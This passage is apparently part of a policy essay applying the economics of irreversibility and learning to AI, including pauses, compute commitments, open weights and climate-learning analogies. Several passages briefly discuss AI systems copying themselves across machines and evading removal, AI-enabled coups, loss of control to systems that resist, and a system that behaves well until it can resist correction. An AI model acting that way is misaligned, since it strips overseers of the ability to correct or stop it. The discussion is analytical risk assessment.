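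Sunstein judges irreversibility by how much it would cost to restore the earlier situation and whether anyone could do so soon enough to matter. Permanence alone does not justify special care, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and hardly anyone takes precautions against it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also notes that a remedy may fall short and that outsiders may never know whether it does. A company that recovers a stolen model from one thief, for example, cannot know who else has a copy.

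Speed matters as well as cost. In the earlier deployment example, a company that could withdraw a harmful system instantly and for free did better by deploying at once, for an expected 10 against 8 for waiting. Suppose that withdrawal is still free but takes a fraction f of the second year, during which the system goes on doing harm. Deploying at once is then worth

2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30f = 10 − 6f,

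which falls below 8 once f is more than a third. A company that needs more than four months to withdraw the system should therefore wait for the research, even though withdrawal costs nothing.

The table applies the test to nine AI decisions and outcomes, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are rough estimates for large cases.

| Decision or outcome | What going back requires | Time needed | What stays lost |
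|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing frontier development | A decision to resume | Days to months | Delayed benefits, perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Passing a law or creating an agency | Repeal or amendment | A day for an executive order, years or decades for an agency | Compliance costs, delayed products |
| Committing money to data centers | Notice, renegotiation, resale or default | 90 days to almost 20 years | Fees owed regardless of use |
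| Depending on AI in companies and government | Tracing and replacing the systems, training staff | Months to years | Transition costs, some human skills |
| Losing secret methods to rivals | Nothing restores secrecy, but better methods can make the old ones obsolete | Never | Part of a technical lead |
| Publishing model weights | Every holder deleting every copy | Never, in practice | Control over who uses the model and how |
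| AI copying itself across machines | Finding and cleaning every machine | Hours if caught early, otherwise years or never | Damage done in the meantime |
| AI-backed concentration of power | The rulers' consent, or a force able to remove them | Decades or never | Self-government |
| Loss of human control | Regaining power over systems that may resist | Possibly never | Potentially everything people value |

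### Pauses and laws

Ending a pause takes only a decision, and scientists have paused and resumed research before. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in December 2017. But some restrictions last much longer, such as the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which began in 1973 and was still in force fifty years later.

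A pause is not fully reversible, because lifting it does not bring back the benefits it delayed. Some patients may have died waiting for a medicine, and deaths are among Sunstein's examples of losses that nobody can recover.

The companies that paused may also have lost their lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best proprietary models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score on a general ability index that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. If only the leading companies paused, a three-month pause might use up most of their public lead.

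That estimate could be too pessimistic. Raschka notes that companies may have better models that they have not released. Some of the followers' progress also depends on the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities. With no new American models to copy, those developers might slow down too.

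Lifting a pause on AI training also doesn't fully restore the earlier situation, because unused computing power can build up in the meantime. If, for illustration, the computing power available for training doubled every year, the first new model after a two-year pause could use four times as much as the last one before it, and nobody would have tested anything in between. Safety researchers would have had two more years to work, but the jump between models would be larger. This jump is avoidable, since a government could limit the size of the first models after the pause, and companies that expected a long pause would buy fewer chips.

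How fast a law can be undone depends on its form. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term in January 2025. Agencies tend to last longer. Congress voted to deregulate American airlines in 1978, but the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled their fares and routes, did not close until 1985. Rinehart's argument against early AI laws is therefore much stronger against a new agency than against an executive order, although the next president can cancel an order while the danger remains.

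### Money and dependence

Companies that expand AI computing commit money many years ahead. In a stock-market filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). An amendment eight days later put the total at $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

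About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments comes with termination rights or depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The other 76 percent has neither, which makes it harder to escape. Radar Digital also reports that $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Around half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest by 2045.

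The terms vary between suppliers. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story about an earlier version of the filing, reports that Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it buys less than it promised. The SpaceX agreement is much looser. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. From December 2026, the remaining 30 months would cost $37.5 billion, while leaving would cost about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion.

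None of this obliges a company to train more dangerous models, since it could use the machines for safety research or to run the models it already has. But fixed payments change what a company loses by stopping. Suppose it pays 100 a year for computing that brings in 90. Stopping saves it 10 if it can cancel the contract, but costs it 90 if it owes the 100 regardless. The commitment therefore gives the company a strong reason to oppose a pause, though a pause is still possible.

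Customers become committed too. The House report compares Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reads the House report as warning that Chinese models, once established, would likewise take several years and billions of dollars to remove. But the chairmen's foreword gives those figures for embedded foreign technology in general, and says that for products built on a downloaded model, replacement "can take months of work". Months is plausible for a company that knows what it is running, because other models can do the kinds of work Smalley lists at Airbnb, DoorDash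 and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Finding the models is the difficult part, since anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. In the deployment example, anything over four months was already slow enough to make waiting the better choice.

Replacing one model with another leaves a company just as dependent on AI. To return the work to humans, it would need people who still knew how to do it. Finding them is easy a year after the change, when the former staff are still looking for jobs, and much harder after fifteen years, when nobody has trained for the work in a decade.

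### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the most clearly irreversible step an AI developer can now take, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. According to the House report, they could do this to the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars of computing. An American developer had found that this model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

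Attackers already use open models. In September and October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even if DeepSeek withdrew the model, it could not recall or disable the copy inside the tool.

This permanence also benefits honest users. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, hospitals, universities and researchers that had already downloaded a model could keep using or studying it. A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off all such users overnight.

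How much a release changes also depends on what people could soon have downloaded anyway. If another company would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release brings the danger forward by three months but makes little permanent difference. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models suggest that withholding a model usually gains months rather than years. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may overstate open models' abilities. A delay of a few months is useful if people spend it, for instance, repairing the software flaws that the model can find, because those repairs make the model less dangerous even though every copy still exists.

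Leaked methods are harder to deal with than leaked weights. Stolen weights give the thief one model, which newer ones will overtake, but someone who learns how a company trains its models can build the successors too, and the company can't take that knowledge back. Often no break-in is necessary, because a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. According to the House report, Chinese companies used the outputs they had collected this way. The American companies can close the fraudulent accounts, but they can't get the outputs back.

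An AI system that copied itself from machine to machine without permission would spread without anyone choosing to download it. Computer worms give some idea of how long removing it could take. The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a repair for the flaw it exploited, and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. A large AI model needs much more powerful hardware than a worm, so fewer machines could run it and their owners would be more likely to notice. But a capable system might change its tactics as people tried to remove it, whereas Conficker changed only when its makers updated it. The outcome would depend heavily on how early someone caught the system, which is one reason some economic models of technology adoption treat irreversibility as a matter of chance.

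### Arguments for lasting lock-in

In all these cases, people who want to reverse a decision still have the power to try. They might lose that power if a small group, or AI systems themselves, took control of governments and armies. Dictators have always needed soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out orders, and many have fallen when those people refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a few leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them.

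Loss of control also has degrees. Engineers can stop a misbehaving agent on a company's network by switching off its machines. In the catastrophic version, the systems can prevent that. Sunstein's essay has a second conception of irreversibility, drawn from environmental ethics, that fits this case. People who mourn an extinct species mean that the loss was unique as well as large, and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. Many people would say the same about humanity losing its ability to govern itself.

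In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the boldest argument for permanence. Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as its rulers' goals, becomes fixed for a very long time. They argue that AI able to do any human mental work would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because documents are ambiguous, founders die and their successors want different things. Digital systems could avoid these problems. Error correction can preserve a description of the goals exactly, and if its meaning is in doubt, the institution can run a stored copy of an original mind and ask it. The staff would be AI systems, which need not die and which the institution could check against stored originals. If most of the world's economic and military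 powers agreed to set up and defend such an institution, nobody else could overthrow it.

This argument is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. It depends on an agreement unlike any in history. A stored mind might also be a poor guide to a world that had changed beyond recognition, because someone would first have to explain that world to it, and the explanation could influence its answer.

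Very long lock-in also requires an extremely low rate of failure. If an institution had a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent. This is a serious problem for claims that lock-in could last millions of years, but the case for precaution doesn't require lock-in to last that long. The same institution would have a 95 percent chance of lasting fifty years, which is far longer than anyone proposes to wait for better evidence about AI.

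MacAskill (2025) argues more broadly in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events in this century could determine the course of the future for a very long time, even if humanity survives and keeps control of AI. A process is path-dependent if early events, even accidental ones, determine where it ends up. Possible causes of lasting path-dependence include AI-enforced institutions, rulers who no longer die of old age, and people's ability to design the values of the beings that come after them. If so, it matters who holds power when these technologies arrive, and a later generation may be unable to correct a bad start.

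Economists have overestimated path dependence before. The QWERTY keyboard used to be the standard example of an inferior design that survived because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the evidence that a rival layout was much faster and found it weak. People often abandon an old path once its disadvantages are large enough. Typists were free to switch, though, whereas the institutions that worry MacAskill could punish anyone who tried to leave.

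*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently without a coup or a rebellious AI. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because their rulers often need little from their citizens.

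There is good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. People could notice it happening while they still had votes and property, and AI systems that worked as intended could warn them and argue on their behalf. Each step would also be small enough to reverse, since a ministry that disliked the results of automating one office could hire people again. But rehiring gets harder each year that nobody trains for the work, and votes protect people only while officials still depend on them. No single decision would look irreversible when someone took it, so a government that waited for an obviously irreversible step before acting might never see one.

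## When expected learning justifies more risk today

In the deployment example, the prospect of learning was a reason to hold back. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that better information never favours the risky choice when that choice is all or nothing and irreversible.

The rule that expected learning justifies more caution today can fail when people choose how much risk to take and can adjust the amount later. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) reports that a number of economists had concluded from this rule that the prospect of better climate science called for larger emissions cuts straight away.

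### How much use to allow

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government decides how much use of an AI system to allow this year (x₁) and next year (x₂). One more unit of use brings a benefit of 40 − x₁ this year or 40 − x₂ next year. The harm comes after both years and depends on total use, and one more unit in either year adds θ(x₁ + x₂) to it. The severity θ is 1 or 5, with equal probability. The government maximizes expected benefit minus expected harm, and x₂ cannot be negative because nobody can undo past use.

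If the government will learn nothing before next year, it must base its plan on the average severity of 3, and the best plan is 5.7 units of risky use in each year. If it will know the severity by next year, the best amount this year is 8 units, followed by another 16 if the harm is mild and none if it is severe. The prospect of learning therefore raises this year's risky use by 40 percent, even though the danger is the same.

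This happens because a government that can stop after bad news keeps total use low when each unit does the most harm. The eighth unit therefore adds 32 of harm on average, which equals its benefit, instead of the 36 it would add without learning.

Suppose next year's benefit starts at 25 instead of 40, perhaps because a safer system will be available. Without learning, the government allows 10 units this year and none next year. With learning, it allows 9 this year, because if the harm proves mild, it will allow another 8 next year, and those will make each of this year's units more harmful.

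| Next year's benefit starts at | This year's use without learning | This year's use with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

### Epstein's theorem

Epstein worked out what determines the direction. He used the statistician David Blackwell's definition of better information, in which one source is more informative than another if every user, whatever their aims, does at least as well with it. A full test report, for example, is more informative than a one-line summary of the same report. Often neither source is better in this sense, because which one is more useful depends on the decision. One test might catch every dangerous system but flag many safe ones, while another never flags a safe system but misses half the dangerous ones.

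An equivalent definition uses beliefs. Let qⱼ be the probability of finding j, and πⱼ the belief that a planner will hold after it. The source is more informative than another, marked with primes, if

Σ qⱼ f(πⱼ) ≥ Σ q′ⱼ f(π′ⱼ)

for every convex function f, meaning one that curves upwards. In other words, better information spreads the later beliefs further apart, although their average is still today's belief.

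Next, let J(x₁, π) be the expected value of the whole problem if the planner chooses x₁ now, later holds belief π, and then makes the best choice of x₂. Write J₁ for the marginal value, which is how much J changes with a little more x₁. Epstein's theorem has three cases:

- If J₁ is concave in π (curving downwards), better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If J₁ is convex in π, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
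- If J₁ is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x₁ and others lower it.

The example with a benefit of 40 in both years shows why. Once this year's use is 8, the later problem contributes −24 to the marginal value of use if the government is sure the harm is mild, −40 if it is sure the harm is severe, and −36 if it still thinks the two are equally likely. The average of −24 and −40 is −32, which is higher than −36. This contribution is convex in the government's beliefs, so expecting to learn more about the harm makes extra use this year more attractive.

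De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains this more intuitively. A planner who expects better information maximises the same quantity as one who does not, plus the value of that information, which can depend on the first choice. When next year's benefit starts at 40, knowing the severity is worth 87 to a government that has allowed 5.7 units and 96 to one that has allowed 8, so expecting to learn favours allowing more use. When it starts at 25, the information is worth 32 after 9 units but only 28 after 10, so expecting to learn favours allowing less. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proved more generally that a change in a decision problem makes information more valuable exactly when it makes the payoff a more convex function of belief.

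In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. Here the prospect of better information leads the planner to pave less at first. Past paving only limits later choices, whereas past use of the AI system also adds to later harm. Epstein also found that some information makes no difference to the first decision. If the planner would pave more after either of two findings, or stop paving after either, being able to tell them apart does not change how much to pave today.

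### A warming model that fits neither condition

Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether learning calls for higher or lower emissions today. The AI example has a similar structure and shows how this can happen when next year's benefit starts at 25. As the government becomes more worried, J₁ at first falls more and more slowly, so this part of the curve is convex. Once the government is worried enough to stop all use next year, it can no longer offset further bad news by cutting back, so J₁ begins to fall much faster and the curve as a whole is neither convex nor concave.

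Ulph and Ulph also found that learning favours caution if the irreversibility constraint would bind even without learning. In the example, this means that a government expecting no news would plan to allow nothing next year. News can then only increase next year's use, which would make this year's units more harmful, so the government should allow less now. A government that plans to keep expanding the use of AI unless it hears bad news does not meet this condition, and learning can justify either more or less use now.

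When Ulph and Ulph put figures into a warming model, the prospect of learning favoured weaker emissions cuts now for most parameter values. This is compatible with the consensus that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing cuts, reported in *Learning and climate change*, which Alistair Ulph co-wrote with Kolstad, Treich and Webster, among others. Learning can justify a somewhat weaker limit, but that doesn't mean it justifies having no limit. In the AI example, a government that ignored the harm would allow 40 units this year, not 8. Like Webster, Lange and Treich's *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* (2008) found no general argument from learning for either higher or lower emissions today.

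### Prudence and the attitude to risk

The government in the example was indifferent to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) dropped that assumption in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. They asked whether economics could support the precautionary principle as stated in the Rio Declaration, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage. They compared two societies facing the same risk, only one of which expects scientific progress, and asked which should do more to prevent harm now.

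In their model, people consume amounts c₁ and c₂ of a product that may turn out to be toxic. A fraction δ of the first amount remains in the environment, and each unit there does damage x, so what people have left in the second period is

w = c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂).

They get utility v(w) from it. Two properties of v determine the result:

A = −v″ / v′ and P = −v‴ / v″.

A is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike a gamble. P is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. Someone can dislike risk without saving more in response to it.

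Better information has two effects in this model. People will manage the second period better, so they expect to be richer then, which encourages them to consume more now. This wealth effect depends on A. But they will also consume much more after good news than after bad, so their final position is more variable as seen from today. Prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now, and the strength of this precautionary effect depends on P.

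Gollier and colleagues proved that the precautionary effect is the larger one only if P exceeds 2A. Their main result covers utility functions for which 1/A is linear in wealth. For other functions, which effect is larger can depend on the particular risk and information, but the P > 2A test still applies if the risk is small or the damage has only two possible values.

The condition is simplest when relative risk aversion is a constant, g, so that people feel the same about gambling a given share of their wealth however rich they are. Then v′(w) = w⁻ᵍ, and differentiating twice more gives

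A = g / w and P = (g + 1) / w.

P is greater than 2A when g + 1 > 2g, or g < 1. More risk-averse people, with g above 1, should consume more of the risky product when they expect better information, because the benefit of managing the future better outweighs the extra variability.

Gollier and colleagues also give a numerical example with a base income of 100 in each period, δ of 0.9 and damage of either 0.8 or 1.15 per unit. Suppose the two damage levels are equally likely, a study will shift the odds to 60–40 one way or the other, and people can remove the toxic stock later. Expecting the study then lowers the best first-period consumption from 10.0 to 8.0 when g is 0.5, leaves it at 5.6 when g is 1, and raises it from 2.9 to 3.2 when g is 2. Estimates of g that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

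If people cannot remove the stock, keeping options open becomes a separate reason for restraint. This reason reinforces the precautionary effect when P exceeds 2A. When P is less than 2A, it works against the wealth effect, and the net result can be more or less restraint. With g at 2, Gollier and colleagues found that a little more information could slightly lower first-period consumption, while still more information raised it.

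### How special are the exceptions?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defended the older view that learning usually favours caution. They argued that P > 2A is sufficient for learning to favour caution but not necessary, because Epstein's theorem gives only a sufficient condition. Their argument has merit when the harm is irreversible, since the value of keeping options open can still favour caution when P is below 2A. But when the harm is reversible and g is above 1, the marginal value is convex, and Epstein's theorem implies that learning never lowers consumption.

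Narain and colleagues also questioned whether risk aversion was responsible. In Epstein's savings problem, people can put money aside before learning what return it will earn. The usual utility function uses one number for both their dislike of risk and their unwillingness to shift consumption between years. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations and found that, however much people disliked risk, learning reduced early saving only if they were unwilling to shift consumption. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) again concluded that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise but fails when willingness to shift consumption is low.

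They regarded the exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. That view is hard to accept for harms that build up. Their 2002 paper discusses only two exceptions, the savings problem and a benefit function with an unusual shape, and leaves out Ulph and Ulph's warming model. Learning also raised this year's use in the AI example, even though the government was indifferent to risk and simply added the two years' benefits together.

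### "We will fix it later"

Someone who accepts more risk from AI now because people will be able to correct mistakes later may therefore be reasoning correctly. The increase from 5.7 to 8 units is a correct response to expected learning, but only if next year's government will be able to reduce use, have good evidence about when to do so, and act on that evidence.

Suppose companies come to depend on the system, so that next year's use cannot fall below this year's. The benefit again starts at 40 in both years. Without learning, the best amount is still 5.7. Expecting the same evidence now lowers it to 4.3 instead of raising it to 8, because the government might discover that the harm is severe and be unable to cut back.

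Weaker evidence also reduces the justified risk. If the government can stop but its test is right only 80 percent of the time, the best amount this year is 6.4.

Good evidence doesn't help if officials ignore it. If a government expects next year's officials to allow the amount of use that would be right for a mild harm, whatever the research shows, it should allow no use this year. Rinehart's argument for waiting to see which AI problems arise before passing laws also depends on how later officials will respond.

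Even if officials can and will respond, the harm may come before they have the chance. In the AI example, harm comes only after the second decision, so the government always has one chance to correct its course. A catastrophe this year would remove that chance. The wealth effect also doesn't apply to extinction, because it depends on people being alive later to enjoy a better-managed future.

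## Slow learning and negative learning about rare catastrophes

A government that plans to correct its mistakes later needs evidence that arrives in time. For a rare catastrophe, the plainest evidence is whether one has happened yet, and a quiet record proves surprisingly little. If a disaster has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent. The largest p they cannot reject is

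1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a disaster has not happened in n years, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its annual risk is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) To exclude a risk of 1 percent a year at that confidence level, people would have to go about 300 years without a disaster.

The last column of the table shows how much the same record should change the beliefs of a planner who initially assigns a 10 percent probability to a yearly risk of 1 percent and a 90 percent probability to no risk.

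| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk not excluded | Planner's belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Running more trials at once can speed up learning. A regulator can watch 300 chemical plants for one year instead of one plant for 300 years, provided that the plants fail independently. But copies of an AI model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If a flaw appears only in a situation that no copy has encountered, a million copies running without incident may provide little more evidence of safety than one.

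Waiting for a long period without a catastrophe to show that a system is safe is also a poor plan. In the first example, the precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 200. If a dangerous system instead has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, it would take about 75 years without a catastrophe for the planner's belief that the system is dangerous to fall from 10 to 5 percent, below which the precaution is not worth taking. More than half of dangerous systems would have caused a catastrophe by then. Without discounting, no plan that relies only on the absence of a catastrophe has an expected cost below 10, the cost of acting at once. Only a catastrophe could prove that the system is dangerous, and nobody could use that evidence if the catastrophe killed everyone.

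Years without a catastrophe may not justify looser policy, even when they are real evidence that the risk is lower. *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) studies a planner who becomes more optimistic as time passes without severe climate damage. In an earlier version of the paper, Gerlagh and Liski found that the best carbon price still rose over the next century, because the price tends to grow with income and the planner's growing optimism only partly offset this.

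### How long it takes to learn from temperature data

Climate scientists don't have to wait for a catastrophe, because every year's temperature tells them something. The difficulty is that natural variation hides the signal. In the simplest case, n observations with random error of variance σ² reduce a planner's initial variance S₀ to

Sₙ = 1 / (1/S₀ + n/σ²).

Once the data outweigh the initial belief, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many observations.

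Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, modeled this kind of learning in the economy and the climate. Their planner did not know the ocean's heat capacity and took about 90 years to infer it from temperatures disturbed by random weather. Leach's *The Climate Change Learning Curve* made both the strength of carbon's warming effect and the persistence of warmth from one year to the next uncertain. A run of hot years could then reflect either, and learning could take thousands of years. Because adding one unknown lengthened learning from decades to millennia, any single estimate of learning time deserves some suspicion.

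Policy may not need the exact answer, though. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, asked how soon a planner could rule out the worst cases. The unknown in their model is a feedback parameter f, the share of one year's warming that carries over to the next. The planner's variance for f changes each year according to

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ / (1 + SₜTₜ²/σ²),

where T is the warming so far and σ is the standard deviation of the weather, 0.11°C. Greater warming therefore makes each observation more informative.

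The planner initially estimates climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 2.76°C, with a 16.5 percent chance that it is 4.26°C or more. Kelly and Tan simulated many possible true values and found that the planner could, on average, reject sensitivities at least 1.5°C above the current estimate after about 9 years at 99 percent confidence, or 15 years at 99.9 percent. Estimating the true value to within 5 percent took about 80 years. The planner can rule out extreme values sooner because a planet with very high sensitivity would already be warming differently, so ordinary years are evidence against them.

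In Kelly and Tan's model, the prospect of learning weakens the case for heavy early precaution. The best initial emissions were 38 percent lower without learning than if the planner had known the climate sensitivity to be 2.76°C, but only 19 percent lower with learning. The model leaves out tipping points and other irreversibilities, however, which Kelly and Tan say would make the planner more cautious. When they made the planner more patient, learning cut the extra precaution by only a quarter rather than half.

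The result carries over to AI only if everyday behaviour is connected to catastrophic behaviour in the way this year's temperature is connected to long-run warming. That is plausible for some dangers, such as a gradual rise in hacking ability. It is much less plausible for a system that behaves well until it can resist correction, since people would see thousands of good days whether or not the system was dangerous.

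Newer climate studies mostly find that learning is slowest when climate sensitivity is high, which is the case that matters most. According to *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* (2014), temperature and ocean data should distinguish a sensitivity of 1.5°C from 3°C by 2030, but 4.5°C from 6°C only by 2065. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, simulated future measurements and treated every parameter of their climate model as uncertain. Thirty more years of data narrowed the range for near-term warming to between 33 and 44 percent of its original width, whatever the truth was. Long-run sensitivity was harder to learn, especially if it was high. With a true value of about 5°C, the central estimate was still 16 percent off in 2100. The upper ocean responds to warming in about ten years but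 the deep ocean takes about 200, and the deep ocean accounts for more of the eventual warming when sensitivity is high.

Evidence may also come only after the damage has begun. Zerbe, Jantre and colleagues (2026), in *Future learning and uncertainty reductions in projections of the Amery Ice Shelf*, generated 100 possible records of ice loss from one part of Antarctica under high emissions. The range for that area's contribution to sea level in 2100 narrowed by only 30 percent. The ranges for 2200 and 2300 shrank to about a sixth of their original size, but mostly after the ice shelf had thinned substantially, around 2150.

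All these studies use simulated data and assume that the planner has the right climate model, which makes them optimistic about learning. They are pessimistic in another way, because they allow learning only from the instruments they simulate. Research that draws on other evidence can be faster than waiting for a longer temperature record. Estimates of climate sensitivity had barely changed for decades when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that it was much better known than before (Sherwood and Forest, 2023, *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*). The panel had combined temperature records with evidence from ancient climates and several kinds of models.

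### Evidence that leaves people less certain

New evidence can also widen the range of plausible outcomes. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, call this "disconcerting learning" and argue that climate science is prone to it. In the simulations by Bauer and colleagues, the range for long-run climate sensitivity after thirty years of data was 40 to 109 percent of its original width, depending on the values assumed to be true.

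The model used by Kelly and Tan shows how this can happen even though the planner's variance for f never rises. Eventual warming in that model is about 0.966 / (1 − f). If scientists think f lies between 0.60 and 0.70, warming lies between 2.4 and 3.2°C. Suppose they then learn that f is higher and narrow its range to between 0.77 and 0.85. Warming now lies between 4.2 and 6.4°C, a range almost three times as wide, even though they know f more precisely.

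A test of an AI system can have the same effect. In the first example, a flag raised the chance of danger from 10 to 31 percent, which left the planner less certain because 31 percent is closer to even odds. The test was still useful, because the flag gave the planner reason to take the precaution. Good evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but particular findings can increase it. Officials who take growing uncertainty as a sign that the science isn't ready, and so wait, may be ignoring the findings that most justify acting.

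### Negative learning

New information sometimes moves beliefs further from the truth, often as people grow more confident in them. Three climate researchers named this "negative learning" in 2008, and their main example was the ozone layer.

In the early 1970s, chemists identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, as a threat to the ozone layer. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) reports that a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences evaluation suggested continued growth in CFC use would destroy 5 to 9 percent of global ozone in a century. By 1984, projections that held emissions at 1980 levels were down to 2 to 4 percent, because emissions had fallen and ozone was less sensitive to them in newer models. The lower projections supported the position of the many governments that preferred to wait and learn.

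In 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone over Antarctica had dropped by about 30 percent. Atmospheric models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere. Expeditions had reported such clouds around the start of the twentieth century, but nobody had understood their importance. Because researchers assumed that reactions on surfaces were too slow to matter, their overall understanding of ozone loss became less accurate even as they measured reactions between gases more precisely.

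Faulty measurements added to the delay. NASA's satellite had recorded the low ozone values, but readings from the South Pole seemed to contradict them. According to RealClimate (2017), the ground team had read the wrong channels on its instrument, and this error slowed NASA's reporting. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but the two most common ones stay in the atmosphere for about 50 and 100 years, so the hole has returned every spring since.

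The researchers found similar errors elsewhere. Many scientists became less worried about the West Antarctic ice sheet in the 1990s, then more worried after nearby ice shelves collapsed. Demographers mistook the American baby boom for a lasting rise in fertility. The researchers' example of nuclear power is less convincing because the forecasts, though still too optimistic, were improving. In the mid-1970s, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest forecast overestimated the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 by a factor of 4.5. A decade later, the lowest international projection was only 40 percent too high. The researchers also picked cases that had gone wrong, so their examples don't show how common negative learning is. By contrast, forecasts of the world's population in 2000 had been reasonably accurate since the late 1950s.

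To estimate the cost, the same researchers modified Nordhaus's DICE model by adding a feedback that begins once warming passes 1°C and eventually raises the warming from doubled carbon dioxide by 40 percent. Every decade from 2000 to 2040, the planner applies Bayes' rule to the temperature record using a model that omits this feedback, and learns the truth only in 2100.

In most cases the planner attributes warming caused by the hidden feedback to climate sensitivity, and so becomes confident in a sensitivity that is too high. The planner still underestimates future warming and cuts emissions too little, because the feedback grows differently over time. Errors in forecasts made 100 years ahead grow as data accumulate. Forecasts for the fixed year 2150 improve but remain far off.

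The average loss, compared with a planner who knew about the feedback all along, is $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. With a hidden feedback that reduces eventual warming by 30 percent, the planner cuts emissions too much, and the average loss is only about $10 billion. Although the two feedbacks differ in strength, the gap suggests that underestimating a danger can be far more expensive than overestimating it. The figures do not isolate the harm done by learning, because a planner who ignored all the data would also not have known about the feedback and might have done even worse.

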